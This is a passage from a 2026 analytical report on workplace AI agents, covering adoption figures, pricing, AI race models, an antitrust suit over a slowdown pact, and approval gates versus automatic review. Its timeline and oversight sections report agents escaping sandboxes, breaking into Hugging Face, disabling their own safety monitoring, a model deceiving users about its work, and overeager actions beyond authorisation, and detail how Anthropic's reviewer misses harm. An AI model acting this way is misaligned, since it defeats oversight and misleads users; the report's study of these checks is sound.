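So far, any gains are hard to see in company accounts. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat across 493 companies outside big tech (Linford, 2026, *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, likewise saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

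Both findings concern AI in general, and they came too early to show much effect from agents that went on sale only in the summer or autumn. Margins can also stay flat when the savings are real, because if competing firms all cut their costs and then their prices, the benefit goes to customers. Still, anyone who expects agents to transform ordinary companies has to explain why these figures show so little sign of it.

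### What adoption figures count

Companies that sell agents publish large numbers, which can refer to any of four things:

- **Accounts with access** belong to people who could use an agent if they wanted to. When OpenAI turned dots on by default for Enterprise customers in December, this number rose without anyone giving a dot a job.
- **Registered agents** are entries in an inventory. An entry may describe an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day or one that somebody built for a demonstration and forgot.
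- **Active agents** have done something within a stated period, such as the past week. Codex's weekly users are a measure of activity, but they are people, and one person may run many agents.
- **Completed work** is what the firm wanted in the first place. The share of calls that Presence resolves on OpenAI's own phone line belongs here.

Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing agents, since its launch in May. The figure counts agents whether or not they are in use, and it includes agents from other companies' platforms. When a firm connects a supported platform, such as Salesforce's, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into its registry. If a company's employees had built 2,000 agents there and 1,900 of them hadn't run since spring, connecting the platform would still add all 2,000 to the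 registry.

The total of 50 million also doesn't distinguish persistent agents from simple programs that answer questions about holiday leave, but it does show that companies have many agents to keep track of. Microsoft measures use and value with a separate set of analytics, which was in preview in November, and acknowledges in its announcement that customers want to know whether their agents are worth the cost. Figures from those analytics on how many agents ran in a given week, and how many of their tasks succeeded, would be much more informative than the total.

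Anthropic's best-known figure comes closer to measuring completed work. When it launched Claude Tag in June, the company said that the agent's internal version creates 65 percent of the code from Anthropic's product team. This implies that the team uses the agent regularly. But the figure describes one team, at the company that makes the agent, doing the kind of work that language models do best, so a law firm or a café chain is unlikely to see similar results.

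Claude's share of the code also can't show how much more the team produces. Suppose its programmers used to write 100 units of code a month. If they now write 35 and Claude writes 65, output hasn't changed, though people may have more time for other work. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 186, output has nearly tripled. Claude's share is 65 percent in both cases. It would also rise if Claude wrote needlessly long code, which someone would then have to review and maintain. Comparing the number of working features released per programmer before and after the team adopted Claude Tag would help distinguish these cases.

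## How the developers compete for the workplace

Most firms start with the agents available in software their staff already use, and few test a dozen before choosing one. Developers therefore compete over which software their agents appear in as well as how well the agents work.

### Five routes into a firm

OpenAI put dots inside ChatGPT, where people who already pay for the app can try one without signing a new contract. Sina Finance (2026) reported that the plans that included dots at launch covered the first one at no extra charge.

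Unlike a chatbot, a dot can work all day for the same flat fee, and OpenAI bears the cost of the extra computing. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called these features "compute-heavy" and said a wide release would need a breakthrough in efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In November OpenAI began sending some of the dots' tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. It says the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder tasks in its own test of everyday errands. Even so, the company reportedly expects to burn $45 billion this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. The flat fee makes sense only if the cost of computing falls faster than customers' use of dots grows.

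Meta plans to pay for Muse differently, by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That keeps the price low for users but gives Meta a reason to prefer an agent that buys things.

Microsoft and Google bundle their agents with an office suite. A firm that keeps its mail in Microsoft 365 already trusts Microsoft with it, so turning on Copilot raises fewer questions than connecting a new vendor's agent. Microsoft 365 also holds the firm's working material. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, counts 90 billion emails and 15 billion Teams messages a week across all customers. TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) illustrates Microsoft's hold on business customers with a November outage of Outlook and Teams, which halted work at firms of all sizes for about a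 day. A firm whose agent depends on the same services could lose the agent along with its email and chat in such an outage. For the developer, the main drawback of bundling is that a fixed-price licence has to cover everyday AI use. Microsoft presumably also pays OpenAI and Anthropic when Copilot uses their models.

Using an agent in Slack or Teams also promotes it to other people at work. When Claude Tag answers a question in a channel, everyone there sees what it can do, including people who would never have installed it. Anthropic gets this exposure without owning an office suite, but it has to work within limits set by the platform's owner.

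OpenAI's engineers install Presence, its agent for customer and staff enquiries, at each firm that buys it, and OpenAI uses general lessons from each installation to improve the product for all customers. This suits a bank that would never trust an off-the-shelf agent, but skilled engineers are expensive and can work with only a limited number of banks at a time.

Microsoft can rely on resellers instead. Its partner network has 500,000 members, many of which set up software for smaller firms. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026) quotes one reseller, Chris Regan of B&R Business Solutions, who called explaining Copilot Cowork and its charges "definitely a new revenue stream". A reseller that recommends using Cowork more may therefore have a financial interest in doing so.

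Developers can also release an agent in stages. OpenAI offered dots to individuals on its $100-a-month Pro plan nine weeks before extending the offer to those on the $20 Plus plan. Microsoft gave Autopilot, its agent for ongoing projects, first to customers in its Frontier early-access programme. The keenest customers pay the most and find the early faults, but everyone else can try a rival such as Muse while they wait.

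### Rivals inside each other's products

Copilot normally chooses a model automatically, but employees can pick one from OpenAI or Anthropic if their firm allows it. Google's agent can run on Claude, and VentureBeat reports that Google expects it will soon be the only one of the largest cloud companies offering all three leading families of closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic, in turn, need access to Slack, Teams and Microsoft 365 to reach the people who work in those apps.

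Anthropic can therefore earn money when a firm chooses Copilot over Claude, but Microsoft keeps the customer. Copilot can also switch to a better model without the firm's employees noticing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told firms to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." The advice is reasonable, but it also suits Microsoft. Hinchcliffe (2026) points out in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* that Microsoft can offer many models while making its own layers, which hold a firm's context and test results, more valuable to keep.

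OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, would rather the firm kept its memory and skills with them and treated Microsoft 365 as a place to fetch files. Since each side also sells to the other, neither can cut off a rival without some harm to its own business.

### Control of the data

A company that controls workplace data can limit other companies' access to it. In May 2025, Slack, whose parent company Salesforce sells its own agents, announced that commercial apps from outside its marketplace could request a channel's history only once a minute and would get at most 15 messages each time. At that rate, an app would need about 46 days to read a million messages. New terms also banned bulk copying of Slack data and using it to train language models.

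Slack had privacy reasons for these rules, since few employees expect another company to keep a copy of their conversations. But the rules also hurt search tools that build their own index of a firm's messages, including some that compete with Salesforce. Apps in the marketplace are exempt from the history limit, but Slack decides which apps to list. Slack kept much higher limits for tools that a firm builds for its own use.

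By November 2026 Salesforce was letting Copilot change details in Salesforce records, such as the stage of a sale, through a plug-in in public preview. Salesforce still decides which changes each user may make. Google is trying to make the location of data matter less. In a preview that began on 9 December, its customers can query data held by Databricks and Snowflake, two data-storage companies, without moving it.

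Competition authorities have already dealt with bundling in office software. After a complaint from Slack in 2020, the European Commission investigated Microsoft for including Teams in its office suites. In September 2025 it accepted binding promises from Microsoft to sell cheaper versions without Teams and to make its products work better with rivals. Those promises concern Teams, but an agent developer could make much the same complaint about Copilot. In late 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft that covered software licensing and AI. In December 2025 the European Commission opened its closest case to agents, an investigation into Meta's policy on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp.

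### What a firm loses when it switches

A connector gives another developer's agent access to a firm's data. Hinchcliffe distinguishes this from portability, which means the firm can move everything it has taught its agent and keep operating. Hinchcliffe says the firm would have to move skills, policy decisions, evaluations, records of past actions and links to data sources.

A skill written in plain English can be copied into another product in a minute, though somebody has to check that the new model follows it the same way. Memory is harder to move because it consists of thousands of small notes in a format that suits one product. If the old agent's note that a certain customer always pays late in August is lost, the new agent would send that customer a stern reminder.

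Suppose a 20-person firm has taught its agent 60 skills, and each takes three hours to move to a rival's agent and retest. At $50 an hour, switching would cost $9,000. If the rival charged $10 less per person each month, the firm would save $2,400 a year, so the move would take almost four years to pay for itself. A small price cut therefore won't win many established customers, and developers have good reason to reach a firm before it has taught skills to a competitor's agent.

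This also helps explain why it costs little to start. Microsoft doesn't charge a new subscription for the core of Microsoft IQ, which gathers a firm's data and working knowledge for its agents. Support for the shared connector standard MCP makes leaving a little easier, but Hinchcliffe would rather see a working test of whether a firm can leave. Before signing, a firm could move the skill for one job, along with its records, to a rival's agent and see what breaks.

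### Paying by the seat or by the task

Developers charge a fixed price per person, a price per piece of work, or a mixture of the two. These were the main published prices in autumn 2026.

| Plan | Price per person per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Dots since 2 December |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100 | Dots since 29 September |
| ChatGPT Business, Standard | $25, or $20 if billed annually | Dots and ChatGPT Work, within usage limits |
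| ChatGPT Business, Premium | $125, or $100 if billed annually | The same features with more usage |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business | $18 to $32 | Everyday AI; larger tasks cost extra |

*OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) also reports a $500 monthly plan. Microsoft's own comparison puts a Claude licence at $20. VentureBeat reported that Google left questions about the price of its agent unanswered when the worldwide rollout began.

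Microsoft charges separately for long-running work. Its licence covers everyday jobs such as summarising a document, while Cowork, Code and Autopilot use credits, which cost one cent each (Asböck, 2026, *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*). *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) reports that a light task, such as a weekly status update, usually uses up to 300 credits, and a medium task, such as preparing a briefing, spreadsheet and presentation for a meeting, up to 700.

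Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, criticised rivals who "put everyday AI work on a meter", arguing that firms will then ration access. Her argument is reasonable for tasks such as summaries, but Microsoft also charges by use for its own persistent agent, which does the kind of work most likely to produce an unexpected bill.

A hypothetical design studio has ten employees. Eight of them each give the agent two light tasks a month, and the other two each give it 20 medium tasks. In this example, a Copilot licence costs $30, and every task is priced at the top of Microsoft's range, which is $3 for a light task and $7 for a medium one. On ChatGPT Business, the studio pays monthly for eight Standard seats and two Premium ones, and stays within its usage limits.

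| Monthly cost | Copilot licences plus credits | ChatGPT Business seats |
|---|---|---|
| Licences or seats | $300 | $450 |
| Tasks for the eight occasional users | $48 | No extra charge |
| Tasks for the two heavy users | $280 | No extra charge |
| **Total** | **$628** | **$450** |
| Total if the heavy users are on holiday | $348 | $450 |
| Total if the heavy users double their tasks | $908 | $450 |

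Copilot is cheaper until the two heavy users have done about 15 medium tasks between them, but this result is sensitive to the price of a task. In Microsoft's example, $40 a month buys 15 jobs, including two responses to requests for proposals, or about $2.67 per job. If every task cost that much, the studio's two bills would be almost identical, at $449 and $450.

ChatGPT's seats also have usage limits. A Premium seat gives five times the usage of a Standard one, according to OpenAI's *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026), and costs five times as much, so its advantage is that it has no five-hour limit. OpenAI planned to introduce a shared limit across ChatGPT and Codex in December, so a programmer's coding could use up the allowance for office tasks such as chasing invoices. Beyond the limit, a firm pays in credits. IT Brief New Zealand reports that $100 bought 2,500 credits,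 or four cents each, and one OpenAI rate card lists a message in agent mode at about 30 credits, or $1.20.

Employees don't choose every task a persistent agent does, so the default spending limit matters. Microsoft set 1 December as the date from which new Copilot Business subscriptions bought through its partners would have usage billing switched on, with a limit of 4,000 credits, or $40, per person. The two heavy users in the example would reach that limit after five medium tasks, unless someone raised it. On ChatGPT Business, work stops when the credits run out, unless the owner has set up automatic top-ups. For Enterprise customers who pay by credit, OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* lists the default limit on extra spending as "No limit". A large firm should set a limit before it deploys a few hundred dots that can find their own tasks.

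The two ways of charging also give developers different incentives. Under a flat fee, each extra task costs the developer money, so it gains from using cheaper models and running fewer checks on the customer's accounts. When customers pay by the task, the developer earns more if the agent finds more to do, whether or not the work is worth doing.

### Does the race weaken safety?

Many people in the industry worry that competition leads developers to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the usual formal version of this argument. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

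The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by *d*.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only with a safety level below *s* − *d*.
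2. Winning this way is worth at most *s* − *d* to the rival, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*.
3. The rival has no reason to cut its safety further as long as *s* − *d* is no greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. This simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.
4. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 percent. Extra teams can raise the risk because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

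According to the EA Forum, the model can describe any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions. Workplace agents fit the condition about precautions fairly well, since testing takes time and approval gates make an agent slower to use. They fit the condition about being first less well, because customers can choose from a dozen agents and Anthropic could still launch Duet after Muse and dots. Switching costs do still give a smaller advantage to the first agent in each firm.

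The model's assumption about disasters fits worst. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally. If a dot sends 300 customers the wrong invoice, OpenAI's reputation suffers and Anthropic may gain a client. Each developer therefore has more reason to be careful than the teams in the model do. The assumption would fit better if a major incident turned firms against agents in general.

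It is less clear whether openness helps. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and these developers publish test scores with every launch. But in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold a slower pace. The results may differ because the older model has a single round, whereas in a race that continues for years, a firm can respond if it notices a rival speeding up.

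#### Launches and incidents

The developers' behaviour during 2026 is better evidence than the models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work and Presence; OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
| 8 September | Meta launches Muse |
| 26 September | Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents have escaped a sandbox again and that the company is pausing training for a second time |
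| 28 September | OpenAI announces that it has scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches dots |
| 21 October | Anthropic opens the waitlist for Duet |
| 2 December | OpenAI turns dots on by default for Enterprise customers |

The events of late September support both sides. OpenAI gave up a new flagship model after finding that it deceived people, which a company willing to release anything would not have done. Yet it launched an always-on agent the next day, three weeks after Meta launched one. Altman and other executives assured users that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, meaning it more reliably does what people intend.

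That assurance covered less of the dots' work from November, when OpenAI started sending some of their tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra to save computing power. Terra may be just as trustworthy, but OpenAI had answered a safety worry by naming a particular model, and within two months it was using others as well. This is more informative than the launch dates because it shows how commercial pressure can change a product after the public has been reassured about it.

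In July, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The statement was about automated AI development, so it is only indirect evidence about office agents, but the same companies build both.

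The latecomers to this market were not obviously the least careful developers. Anthropic answered Muse and dots with a waitlist, and Google kept its agent in private preview for two months while rivals signed up customers. If racing pressure were the main influence, the latecomers should have been the least careful, a result that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives in its title.

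#### Do buyers and staged releases keep developers careful?

Developers can reply that business customers won't buy an agent they can't control. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which customers' refusal to buy could discourage teams from ignoring safety. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety goes faster. But people may find out, and then nobody adopts its product.

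Suppose ignoring safety makes a developer 50 percent faster. Against a careful rival, its market share rises from 50 to 60 percent. If the precautions themselves cost almost nothing, ignoring safety loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six.

Demanding customers seem to have shaped some of the products, such as Presence, with its practice conversations and approval rules. VentureBeat reported that between October and December Google answered several questions about how its agents identify themselves and keep private work separate from shared work.

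Buyers will mostly find out only about problems that affect them. A customer who receives a wrong demand for payment from a design studio may blame the studio without learning which agent wrote it. Buyers also can't easily tell whether a model is deceptive in ways that rarely show. OpenAI's customers learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because the company told them. A self-employed subscriber paying $20 a month has no security department to vet an agent before they connect a bank account to it.

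Releasing dots in stages is weaker evidence of OpenAI's caution than it sounds. OpenAI says it worked with Pro subscribers to make dots more reliable, and a fault that reaches a small group does less damage than one that reaches everybody. But Fry named efficiency as what had to improve before a wider release. A company that was short of computing power and didn't care about safety would also have started with its most expensive plan. OpenAI would give much better evidence of caution by publishing a list of the faults found among Pro users and what it fixed before December.

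### May rivals agree to slow down?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, all the teams could be better off if they agreed to be safer. Such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" (quoted in Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

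Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). He also said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026).

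Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that an agreement among the main rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition makes the subscriptions less valuable. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, rests on the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

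The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Much therefore depends on whether four executives made an agreement by publicly approving of the same idea. Courts can find an agreement without a signed contract, but they require more evidence than companies behaving alike. Altman's promise to match Anthropic could be evidence of an agreement or ordinary competition over who looks safer.

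A good motive may not be enough to make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. But industries often write technical safety standards together without breaking the law. Rivals who agreed on a common test for whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email would probably face less legal risk than rivals who agreed to delay their next models.

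Some critics of the waiver suspect the companies' motives. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and argues against letting the industry regulate itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies talking privately about safety could also discuss launch dates and prices. But the plaintiffs' alternative relies on competition to produce responsible companies and, like relying on business buyers, works only for failures that customers notice.

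A US waiver would leave the question open in Europe, where, Constantin notes, there is nobody to ask for one. Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies that slow down to obey a law haven't agreed with one another to do so. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September. On 1 December Amodei again asked the federal government to impose rules on all the leading developers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".

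## Human approval and automatic review

Amodei wants Congress to set rules for developers, but for now most checks on a workplace agent are ones that its developer builds in and the firm using it turns on. An *approval gate* stops the agent until a person allows its next action. *Automatic review* is a software check, often by another model, that allows, blocks or escalates an action before it happens. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both shifted many approval decisions from people to software.

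### One invoice, six layers

Suppose the design studio's agent has corrected the $4,000 invoice and proposes to email it to the customer.

Ordinary software can first compare the action with fixed permission rules. According to Anthropic, an administrator on Claude's Team plan can set a connector to "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Anthropic also says that a Claude Code rule forbidding an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips approvals. Such rules are dependable but crude. They can stop all email to customers but can't detect an incorrect invoice.

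A dot has read-only access when it does work nobody asked for, so it can discover the late payment on the invoice but can't write to the customer about it.

Riley reports that any action by a dot that could touch the owner's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review. OpenAI released a check of that name for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the Codex check as a separate agent that replaces the user in approving or denying actions at the edge of the sandbox. Before that, Codex users had to choose between frequent interruptions and full access with little oversight.

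At an approval gate, a person sees a proposed action and allows or refuses it. Dots request approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge. The builder of a workspace agent can require permission for particular steps. OpenAI's examples are sending an email, editing a spreadsheet and adding a calendar event.

Monitoring follows the agent's behaviour over time. OpenAI's monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. If the studio's agent suddenly sent 40 invoices in a minute, a monitor might stop the next one, but it couldn't recall the first 40. A pause can also leave a job half done, with the old invoice cancelled and the new one unsent. Monitoring can also fail. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

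Finally, an audit log records what the agent did. Administrators can retrieve every workspace agent's configuration, updates and runs through OpenAI's Compliance API. A log doesn't prevent mistakes by itself, but the studio can use it to find out which other customers received a bad invoice.

| Product | Checks before an action | Oversight during and after | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
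| Dots | Read-only access during unrequested work; automatic review; approval for sensitive actions | Monitoring that can pause or stop the dot | OpenAI sets the safeguards; the owner decides what the dot may do without asking |
| Workspace agents | Limits on apps and actions; approval for chosen steps | Run records; administrators can suspend an agent | The builder, within limits set by administrators |
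| Presence | A list of approved actions; approval or handover to staff | Guardrails during conversations; review of those that went badly | The customer, with help from OpenAI's engineers |
| Claude | Connector policies; automatic review or manual approval | In Claude Code, repeated blocks bring the user back in | Administrators set connector policies; Anthropic sets the default mode |
| Claude Tag | The channel's permissions | Audit view of scheduled and one-time tasks | Administrators |
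| Gemini agent | A filter on outgoing tool calls; approval before a personal mini sends anything outside the firm | A console where administrators can switch off access | Google and the firm's administrators |

Automatic review often replaces human approval rather than adding to it. Anthropic's Chrome extension has three settings. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In Auto mode, software reviews each action, blocks what looks unsafe and sometimes pauses to ask the user. In Skip mode, Claude acts without automatic review or requests for approval. On some websites, Anthropic requires approval for every action. Elsewhere, an invoice sent in Auto mode may reach the customer without anyone at the studio reading it.

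Many people never change their settings, so they use whichever mode is the default. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March and made it generally available in Claude Code on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. In late October, Anthropic began extending that default to most Claude apps on those plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations.

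### Why approval weakens with scale

In a hypothetical firm, 200 employees have five agents each, and every agent proposes 20 actions a day that need approval. Reviewing these 20,000 requests at 15 seconds each would take about 83 hours a day, the full working day of more than ten people.

Spread evenly, this comes to 100 requests and 25 minutes a day for each employee, which a manager might accept. An employee can read the customer's name and the total on an invoice in 15 seconds, but needs far longer to open the order and compare it with the invoice. If a proper check takes two minutes, the firm needs 667 hours a day, or three hours and 20 minutes from each employee.

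Few firms would pay for that, so employees will probably approve faster. The settings will still require approval and the log will still show a person's name beside each action, but nobody will be checking the invoices. Adding agents makes this worse because each one creates more requests for the same number of people to review.

### How people approve in practice

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a job. People may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may have stronger opinions about it.

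A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An employee who gets 100 requests a day would reach 50 by about midday.

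The automatic check already worked fairly well, and requiring human approval as well would have added very little. The testers approved almost everything and caught only six commands that the check missed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The testers had less at stake than an employee would, because the code wasn't theirs. A bookkeeper may also spot a wrong price more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous command in a long line of code. Anthropic, which designed and published the comparison, also benefits when customers leave Claude running for longer. But the gap is so large that these objections are unlikely to explain all of it.

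Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the harm.

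Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62 percent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Others had written permission rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as a rule allowing any Python program. Auto mode does not apply these broad rules.

#### Watching instead of approving

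Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch between Claude starting work and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users.

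Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. The reasons for the interruptions give this some support. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to correct Claude or supply missing technical details, at 32 percent, while 17 percent came from users who thought Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction.

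The same research covers agents that other companies built on Claude. By Claude's own classification, people had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls in the simplest tasks but only 67 percent in the most complex ones, which are the hardest to check afterwards.

Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but it won't stop to ask about a wrong order number if it is confident the number is right.

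#### Automation bias

Psychologists described these problems long before language models. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had an automated aid that usually warned them of events they had to respond to, and others had only the instruments. On events the aid missed, participants who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it.

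Similarly, an employee who knows that software has already reviewed an invoice may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the invoice is correct.

People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Approval requests resemble the second case, since nearly all of them are fine.

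In their 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent it. Sending employees fewer approval requests is more likely to help than telling them to concentrate.

### How automatic review decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's own check in detail. The company designed the check for coding, so an office version may differ. An action passes through up to three tiers.

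1. Software immediately allows tools that only read or search, along with anything that the user's narrower rules permit.
2. It also allows changes to files inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to a model that acts as the reviewer, including commands, web requests and the use of outside services.

The reviewing model works in two stages. It first checks each action quickly, outputting only yes or no and leaning towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the model processes the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. This saves money because most actions don't need the slower second stage.

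The reviewer gets the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain hostile text.

The reviewer is better at catching actions the user didn't authorise than mistakes in actions the user did authorise. In one real case, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The reviewer can block this because the user never named that job. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the check stopped it. But if the studio's owner says "send the corrected invoice" and the agent puts the wrong total on it, the email is still authorised. Without the tool results, the reviewer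 can't check whether the $4,000 came from the accounts or the agent made it up.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. The quick pass alone flagged 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the overeager ones. Adding the slower reading cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Because that miss rate comes from only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

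In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. This problem will come up all the time for office agents, since an owner who approves a stern letter to one late payer hasn't agreed to send one to every late payer.

### The false-alarm problem

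When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate check can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a check catches 95 percent of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million actions, it would flag 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
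| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Allowed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 percent, are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* is the share of harmful actions that the check catches and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, even a small *f* can make most alarms false. For half the alarms to be right in this example, the check could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless actions.

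In Anthropic's tests, automatic review had a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent and caught 83 percent of overeager actions. At those rates, if 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, about 2 percent of alarms would be correct. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies by firm and kind of work.

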